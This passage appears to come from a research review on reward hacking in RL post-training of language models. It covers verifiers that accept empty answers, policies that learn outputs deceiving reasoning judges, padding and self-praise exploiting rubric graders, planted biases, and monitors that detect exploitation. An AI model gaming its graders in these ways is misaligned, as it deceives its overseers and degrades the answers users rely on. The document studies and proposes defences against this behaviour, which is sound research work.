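The run with xVerify-3B showed no such exploitation. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Huang and colleagues recommend direct-verdict verifiers partly for this reason. But two verifiers that reason, General-Verifier and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, were not exploited during training either, even though they accepted many empty answers in the fixed test. xVerify's near-zero rates in that test are therefore better evidence for it than its one training run.

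Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find what would have fooled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The result may also be partly due to chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which 5 of 10 training runs with the same type of judge collapsed. GPT-4o, the reference point, could also miss some exploitation, since it accepted 14.6% of the empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' test.

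Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when their own training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B as the only verifier. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and 94% of its responses to new questions were the same phrase with no answer. The verifier still marked about 90% of the responses correct.

### Random and exploitable errors

Why some inaccurate verifiers still train good policies becomes clearer if an incorrect response earns the reward with probability ρ⁺ and a correct one misses it with probability ρ⁻. The average advantage of a correct response is then

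J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

On a set of maths problems, Cai and colleagues measured a ρ⁺ of 33.6% and a ρ⁻ of 16.2% for a language model, which gives a J of 0.50. A rule-based verifier had rates of 0% and 10.4%, which gives a J of 0.90. In theory, if the errors are random, a policy trained with the language model learns more slowly than one trained with the rule-based verifier, but still in the right direction because J is positive.

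Gupta and Joshi find that policies tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on the maths benchmark MATH-500, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But tolerance depends on the policy, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

An error that the policy can trigger deliberately is more dangerous. Suppose a policy solves 60% of its problems and the verifier judges all its genuine attempts correctly. If the verifier also accepts one particular empty response 90% of the time, the policy can raise its average reward from 0.6 to 0.9 by always giving that response instead of attempting the problems. A check of the policy's early responses would show a ρ⁺ of zero, because the policy had not yet produced the empty response. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who made the verifier faulty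 on purpose, an error of this kind cut the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Training a verifier to reject empty responses can help. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 truncated solutions, all labelled incorrect, to the data behind Multi-sub RM. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and matched GPT-4o's agreement with human graders. Zhao and colleagues did not use it to train a policy. Li, Wu and Liu tested a similar remedy in policy training, and it prevented all the collapses caused by false acceptance. But new attacks on the improved judges still succeeded between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

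## Policies trained against non-reasoning and reasoning judges

Creative writing and general advice have no reference answer, so the judge's score is often the only reward. As with verifiers, training shifts the policy's responses towards whatever the judge overrates, including kinds of response too rare to show up in a test on fixed responses.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, shows how this happens. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the algorithm turns each score r into an advantage:

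advantage = (r − mean score in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a judge gives a 9 to one response in 1,000 that deserves a 1, and correctly gives the rest a 6. A test set of 738 responses may well contain no overrated responses. A policy that writes eight responses to each of 117,000 prompts will produce about 940 of them in one pass, even before training makes them more common. An overrated response will usually be the only one in its group, with an advantage of about +2.6, compared with −0.4 for each of the other seven.

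When the other responses in a group all get the same lower score, an overrated response gets the same advantage whether it scores 6.1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Even a tiny bias can therefore influence the policy.

### Judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared non-reasoning and reasoning judges in training. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard for both the judges and the policies. The experiment had four steps:

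1. gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length about some 164,000 responses to general instructions and gave each a whole-number score from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its score, and then went through reinforcement learning.
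3. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on about 117,000 other instructions.
4. gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

In the reinforcement learning stage of step 2, a judge received a reward of 1 − d²/81 for a score d points from gpt-oss-120b's, and −1 for an invalid score. A score two points off therefore still received 0.95. This stage mainly improved formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

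The policy's reward in step 3 is the judge's **expected score**, which weights each possible score x by the probability p(x) that the judge gives it:

reward = Σ x p(x)

If a judge gives probabilities of 0.1 to a 6, 0.6 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the reward is 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2. Suppose a bold heading shifts the probabilities to 0.55 for a 7 and 0.45 for an 8. The most likely score is still 7, but the reward rises to 7.45, so GRPO will reinforce the heading.

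A non-reasoning judge that produces such a reward works much like a scalar reward model, but its reward stays between 0 and 9, and it learned from individual scores instead of preference pairs. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about scalar reward models.

### How the policies developed

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen3 models generally agreed more with gpt-oss-120b when they reasoned. Fine-tuning raised agreement for both kinds of judge and left only a small gap between them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge reached 87.8, slightly above the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at 85.9. A developer choosing between these two based on fixed responses would pick the non-reasoning judge.

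Training against non-reasoning judges gave clearly different results from training against reasoning judges. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got close to the maximum score from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the Llama policy for drifting away from its starting point, but its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell at all four penalty strengths they tested with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

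The scores gpt-oss-120b gave to policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The rise came from outputs that deceive language-model judges. Such outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the opponent. The same policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies did less well.

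The reasoning judges were therefore no safer as a source of reward. Policies trained against them also learned to exploit their errors, but gpt-oss-120b made the same errors and so gave these policies high scores. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading the outputs. No human raters scored the policies, so it is unclear whether the slow rise in scores over the first several hundred steps reflected better responses.

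### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out why gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies rose in one case and fell in the other. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on fixed responses and how the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b later changed.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
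| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fall |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fall |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rise |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rise |
| Reasoning, 4B, no copied reasoning | 85.1 | Fall |
| Reasoning, 8B, no copied reasoning | 86.0 | Fall |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Fall |

Distilling gpt-oss-120b's reasoning into the judges mattered most. Without this step, the reasoning judges learned only from whether their scores were right. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained against them went in opposite directions. Reasoning before the verdict was evidently not enough to produce the rise.

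Longer reasoning also helped by this measure. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. The low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples, compared with about 164,000 for the high-effort one, because the researchers kept only examples on which gpt-oss-120b gave the same score at both levels. The smaller training set could explain part of the difference.

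**Rubrics** improved the non-reasoning judge's agreement but did not prevent the fall. gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each instruction, and the judge received them during training and while scoring the policy. The judge's agreement of 89.7 is the highest in the table.

**Pairwise judging** produced the same pattern in a test with the Llama policy and 8-billion-parameter judges. Each response's reward was the share of the policy's other responses to the same prompt that it beat. On fixed pairs, the non-reasoning judge matched gpt-oss-120b's choice 90.0% of the time and the reasoning judge 94.8%. The policy trained against the reasoning judge again succeeded by deceiving judges. It scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard-V2's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. Pairwise training took about six times as long as training with individual scores.

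Very small reasoning judges did not produce a lasting rise in gpt-oss-120b's scores. Policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart, but their scores then declined too. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, led to little improvement.

### Errors shared with the standard

A simple model explains why a judge makes an unreliable standard for another judge. Split each score into the response's true quality q, an error s that both judges make, and an error that only one of them makes (t for the training judge and u for the standard):

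training judge's score = q + s + t

standard's score = q + s + u

Training raises the first sum in any way available. In this made-up example, the training judge gives each of three policies two more points, while u stays the same.

| Change in the policy | q | s | t | Training judge | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes better responses | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Exploits the training judge's own error | −3 | 0 | +5 | +2 | −3 |
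| Exploits a shared error | −3 | +5 | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The standard can be used to detect the second policy but not to distinguish the third from the first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training against the non-reasoning judges produced policies like the second, and training against the distilled reasoning judges produced policies like the third. A judge trained to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably also reproduces its errors, which would make s larger and t smaller.

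Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective when the goal is a high score from the standard, and their results support this. The results do not show that reasoning judges train better policies, and the outputs the researchers read suggest the opposite.

Checking with a second judge helps only if that judge makes different errors. GPT-4.1, which was also deceived on Arena-Hard-V2, comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so it is not a very independent check. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured how often several judges reject the same correct answers. Most of the other judges also rejected 61% to 88% of the correct answers that one judge rejected, but only 16% to 36% of those it accepted. Reward hacking depends instead on bad answers that judges accept, and the overlap could be different for those.

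### A study with the opposite ranking

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also trained creative-writing policies against Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning, but the non-reasoning judges did better. Their standard was a non-reasoning Qwen3-32B judge trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs.

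This standard labelled the training data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the label, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and rewarded for reaching the right verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed more closely with the standard on fixed pairs.

During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt. The judge compared them in both orders, and training made the policy more likely to write the one it preferred. The standard then compared stories from different stages of training to give each stage an Elo rating, as in chess. The table shows the highest rating reached by training with a non-reasoning judge minus the highest reached by training with a reasoning judge.

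| Policy | Judge | Difference in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average difference is 126 points, so on the usual Elo scale the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge would win about 67% of comparisons. Its rating also fell less after the peak, by an average of 60 points rather than 130. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the recorded comparisons. Repeating the training could change the ratings by more than the intervals indicate.

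Even among reasoning judges, accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicted how highly the trained policy would be rated. In one test, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training. The policy trained against the version with 79.2% accuracy was rated higher than the policy trained against a later version with 82.3%.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were not trained on the standard's reasoning, since the standard produces none. They therefore resemble the judges that Liu and colleagues trained without copied reasoning, which also did badly. In both studies, the judges that trained the highest-rated policies worked the same way as the standard. The model of shared errors predicts this, although two studies are too few to establish a pattern. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility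 that their non-reasoning judges and standard share preferences that human readers don't have.

A check with another judge, Qwen3-235B, was inconclusive. It preferred the story from the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, and it belongs to the same model family as the other models in the study. High ratings also did not guarantee varied writing. When the policy and the non-reasoning judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak rating opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so even the ranking by this standard cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

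### How a verdict becomes a reward

GRPO needs a numerical reward, so a generative judge's choice between two responses must be converted into a number, and the conversion method affects how the judge compares with scalar models. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained scalar and generative judges on the same 40,500 labelled preferences. The generative judges also learned from the annotators' written explanations. On fixed pairs, a 3-billion-parameter generative judge clearly beat the scalar one, but most of this lead disappeared during policy training when the reward was the probability that a response beats the policy's most likely response.

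Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge's probabilities. After reasoning its way to a verdict, a judge may give a probability near 1 to both a slightly better response and a much better one, so the reward hardly distinguishes them. Their alternative rewards each response by how many of the policy's other responses to the same prompt it beats. With eight responses per prompt, the reward is a whole number from 0 to 7.

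The table shows results in per cent for a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before answering. A language model judges the responses on AlpacaEval 2, while MATH-500 has known correct answers.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B judge | MATH-500, 3B judge | AlpacaEval 2, 8B judge | MATH-500, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Generative, reasoning, probability | 31.4 | 44.8 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
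| Generative, no reasoning, probability | 32.4 | 43.0 | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| Generative, reasoning, number of wins | 36.4 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 46.4 |

Before this training, the policy scored 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.8% on MATH-500. Counting wins improved the chat results by more than replacing the scalar model with a generative judge did, but the policy may partly have learned what AlpacaEval's judge overrates. The maths results would not reflect this, and they also favour counting wins, but each has a standard error of about two points, so the differences are uncertain. Counting wins doesn't protect against deception either, since deception arose with the pairwise judges of Liu and colleagues, which used nearly the same reward.

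In a smaller comparison from online shopping, *SHE* (2025) trained a model to assess how relevant products are to a search. The model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 77.0 with ordinary training, 77.3 with a scalar reward model added and 77.7 with a generative one. With about 13,000 test examples, the 0.4-point difference between the two reward models could be due to chance.

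### Checks against correct answers

If problems have known answers, a policy can be checked without a second judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems. The judges received each problem and solution but no reference answer. The reward came from the probabilities they gave to "Yes" and "No" without reasoning. Each cell below shows the percentage before training and after 150 steps.

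| Policy | Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |

Acceptance rose in every case, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. In one accepted solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added the numbers to get 31 instead of 41. Such errors are harder to spot than an empty response, and a second judge could easily miss them too.

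Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but size did not guarantee robustness across families. After training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 58% of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's answers, Llama-3.1-8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 94%. As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

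*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides some evidence that reasoning helps on maths problems. In one version of the training, a critic responded to the policy's answer before the judge gave its verdict. A judge with its reasoning switched off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words was much less robust than the standard version. Both changes made it harder for the judge to solve the problem itself. The result fits the tests on fixed responses, where reasoning helped most on questions that a judge could work through, but it provides little evidence about creative writing.

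### A comparison with human raters

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a human comparison between policies trained with a scalar reward model and policies trained with a generative judge. The generative judge received two pieces of writing, set out criteria for them, wrote a critique and scored each one. The scalar model was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, while the generative judge started from about 10,000 selected pairs. On an in-house creative writing test, the scalar model picked the better text 64.7% of the time and the generative judge 57.5%.

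Despite this, the human raters slightly favoured the policy trained with the generative judge. Of its 166 responses, they rated 28 better than the other policy's, 18 worse and 120 about the same. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.18 in a sign test). The policies were also trained with different algorithms, and only the generative judge compared responses directly.

The difference was larger for policies trained from a base model without prior fine-tuning on writing. The policy trained with the scalar model wrote responses about 45% longer than those of the policy trained with the generative judge, with roughly seven times as much text explaining or praising its own work. Jia and colleagues report that some of its responses became unreadable during training. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, an automated writing benchmark, higher than any other model they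 tested. But it scored 2.83 on their own evaluation model, trained on human preferences for similar writing tasks, compared with 3.84 for the generative-judge policy. The human raters did not assess these two policies.

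## Policies trained against rubric graders

When a rubric grader supplies the reward, a policy gets more reward each time the grader marks another criterion as met. The policy can increase its reward without improving if it produces responses that the grader wrongly marks as meeting a criterion. It can also meet the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two failures separately.

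### Credit that stronger graders reject

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. In an earlier comparison on a fixed set of responses, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B.

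Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policy's responses to 300 test questions. The researchers looked at criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference models reject / weight of all new credits

If the new credits have weights of 3, 3 and 2, and all three models reject only the last, the rate is 2/8, or 25%.

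With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions, with no upward trend. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose about as much as it did for the 7-billion-parameter policy.

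Part of the rise may come from how it is measured. Once a policy stops improving, it earns few new credits that it deserves, so the grader's random mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also suggest a real decline. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weaker grader still improved on the original policy, but continuing past step 200 undid about a fifth of the gain.

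GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B during training, but the mix of causes was nearly the same and changed little over time. The main causes were crediting responses that only partly met a criterion, didn't state the required content, or only matched its topic. A test on fixed responses can therefore show which kinds of mistake a policy will exploit, even if it underestimates how often they will occur.

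Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't require a second grader. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without the rubric. Within each run, the signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference models' scores and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked. The signal can't detect a bad rubric because the responses written with the rubric are its target.

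### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence in Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the policies on rewards from GPT-4o-mini and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On difficult HealthBench questions, the largest policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Both studies come from Scale AI and share an author, so this is not an independent replication.

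Yang and colleagues randomly removed some of the rubric's criteria at each training step to make the reward harder to exploit. All responses to the same prompt were graded on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. A stock opening that satisfies "well-organised" earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

Removing about half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave the largest policy over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. It barely changed the peak scores but slowed the decline that followed, though the science policy still lost 16 points. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better policy than training past the peak with criteria removed. Each condition had only one run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

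### Biases planted in the score

Ordinary training makes it hard to trace reward hacking to one bias, because several act at once and true quality is unobservable. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a grader's score as

score = true quality + effect of biases + noise

In this model, reward hacking occurs when the average effect of the biases rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. To observe this, the researchers planted a known bias:

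training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The ordinary score is a proxy for true quality, although it has its own biases.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on either instruction-following or medical prompts, with a bonus for one of four features in each run. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings to instruction-following responses or a fixed structure to medical ones.

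The table shows when exploitation began in the other six. The researchers counted exploitation as starting once the training score had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature appeared more often in unsuccessful responses.

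| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction-following | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction-following | Fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise took longest to spread, probably because responses that contained it tended to do the task badly and so received less reward at first. Features that were not associated with poor work spread sooner. The pattern is clear, but it comes from six runs with one small policy.

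Once exploitation began, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in every run except the one where the feature was a fixed structure. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced that structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, which may explain why it spread more slowly.

From a starting HealthBench score of 42.8, training on medical prompts raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bias but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. Evaluation by another judge did not always reveal such damage. The instruction-following policy that learned self-praise scored higher than the one trained without a planted bias on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses (10.5 against 8.5), but lower on IFBench, which tests whether responses follow instructions (23.7 against 33.3).

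Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for signs of exploitation. It received the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps when it used the same underlying model. A monitor that examined a fixed set of steps one at a time missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Natural biases may also be harder to find than a single feature with a fixed bonus.

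### Higher rubric scores for worse responses

A more accurate grader cannot correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the original medical policy with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B. Their three reference models judged pairs of responses with and without the rubric.

On the 432 questions where neither method produced a tie, the majority preferred the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric and the original policy 82% of the time without it. These percentages come from the published counts and differ slightly from those in the paper's text. The same stronger models gave both sets of verdicts, so the training grader's mistakes cannot explain the disagreement.

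The reference models also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewards the presence of something, such as "lists at least three symptoms", and only 9% concerns errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

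Longer responses also contained more false claims, but each claim was not clearly more likely to be false. When the policy met more presence criteria on a given question, the number of false claims tended to rise (correlation 0.20), while the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (correlation −0.01).

The ratings may overstate the fall in quality. They come from language models whose prompt asks about conciseness, and many recent judges give padded answers lower scores even when told to ignore length. Human readers might value some of the added detail, but they would probably still object to the extra false claims, especially in medical advice.

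### Charging for unnecessary and false content

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the usual rubric reward as recall, the weighted share of the desired content that a response contains. A false or unnecessary sentence does not lower the reward unless a criterion forbids it, and each extra sentence might satisfy another criterion. One policy trained this way answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off, and then repeated the advice in several longer versions.

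Their alternative, FORK, combines recall with **precision**, the share of the response that is both necessary and correct. After the usual grading for recall, a language model does the following:

1. It divides the response into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
2. It matches each unit with the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one point of credit, which its matching units share equally.
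3. It chooses a credit threshold for the response. Units that reach the threshold count as necessary.
4. It checks separately whether each unit is factually correct.

The reward is then

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall have equal weight. A larger β favours recall.

A rubric for the question about blue skies and red sunsets might give 3 points for explaining scattering, 3 for sunlight's longer path at sunset and 2 for why the sky isn't violet. The table shows a long response, with a threshold of 0.5.

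| Sentence | Criterion | Credit | Necessary | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air scatters blue light more than red. | Scattering | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| Red light scatters less than blue. | Scattering | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| The sky looks blue because of this scattering. | Scattering | 1/3 | No | Yes |
| At sunset, light crosses more air and loses most of its blue. | Sunset | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Our eyes are less sensitive to violet. | Violet | 1 | Yes | Yes |
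| The sky also reflects the sea. | – | 0 | No | No |
| Many painters have admired sunsets. | – | 0 | No | Yes |
| Some sunsets are brighter than others. | – | 0 | No | Yes |

This long response meets every criterion, so its recall is 1, but its precision is 2/8, or 0.25. A short response with only the first and fourth sentences has a recall of 6/8, or 0.75, so it would lose under the usual reward. But its precision is 1, because each sentence earns a full point of credit. With β = 1, the short response gets a reward of 0.86 and the long one gets 0.40. Adding only the sentence about violet to the short response would raise its reward to 1.

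The credit rule is also flawed, because repeating the point about scattering makes all three sentences count as unnecessary, including the first. Deleting the two repetitions would raise precision to 3/6 and the reward to 0.67. A lower threshold can reduce this problem, but it also lets more repetition pass.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with several rewards, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, without seeing a rubric, preferred the trained policy to the original. The last column gives response length as a multiple of the original policy's.

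| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Usual rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Usual reward with criteria for necessity and accuracy | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 1.5 |

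FORK avoided most of the padding but slightly lowered recall. With β = 1.25, recall matched the usual reward's at 35.8%, and the win rate on science questions rose to 61.5%, from 38.6% under the usual reward.

Adding necessity and accuracy as rubric criteria barely helped. Rubrics in this collection have about 26 criteria each, so two more probably carry too little weight to offset the reward for extra content.

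The overall-preference reward did almost as well as FORK. The overall-preference grader compared each response with one from the original policy, considering rubric coverage, necessity and accuracy together. With a different evaluation prompt, FORK won more often on this test set (84.8% against 80.8%) but slightly less often on HealthBench (88.6% against 89.4%). Penalising unnecessary and false content therefore seems to matter more than judging each criterion separately. FORK has a clearer advantage in rubric coverage.

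The high win rates also make the improvement over the original policy look larger than it was. GPT-5.4's average overall rating rose only from 4.94 to 5.20 out of 7. Completeness improved from 4.83 to 5.73, but factual correctness barely changed, going from 4.90 to 4.81. The usual reward lowered the overall rating to 3.29, so much of FORK's benefit came from preventing that decline.

### Stronger graders and reasoning

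A stronger grader reduces both failures but doesn't eliminate either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even the better science policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original when judged without a rubric.

Ryu and colleagues' results show that an accurate grader can help very little when the reward measures only coverage. Their grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave verdicts on criteria that correlated more closely with those of frontier models than GPT-OSS-120B's did (0.72 against 0.61, on 40 responses). Training with the usual rubric reward still produced a policy that lost almost every comparison with the original.

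The role of reasoning is less clear. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before its verdict and GPT-4o-mini does not, but they also differ in training and general ability. Training policies against the same grader with reasoning on and off would isolate the effect of reasoning. Rubrics also don't remove the need for a better judge, since they did not stop the decline with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judge.

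### Rubric rewards and scalar reward models

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues for rubrics over scalar reward models. It traces over-optimisation to errors among the highest-scoring responses and presents rubrics as an effective remedy. A rubric can state a general principle directly, while a Bradley–Terry model has to infer it from many preference pairs. In the paper's experiments, adding 5,000 responses from other sources to 5,000 from the policy did not help a Bradley–Terry model guide the policy.

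That argument is mainly about the amount of data. The paper acknowledges that scalar models have succeeded with up to 20 million samples, so its result does not show that rubrics would beat a scalar model trained on that much data. Ryu and colleagues describe the paper's refined rubrics as delaying over-optimisation, which is a weaker claim than saying they prevent it.

Viswanathan and colleagues also favour rubrics. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, they turned checklist scores into preference pairs for direct preference optimisation. Ryu and colleagues report that Viswanathan's team added general criteria against excessive or off-topic content after the policy began writing long introductions. The advantage of a checklist may therefore depend on such penalties.

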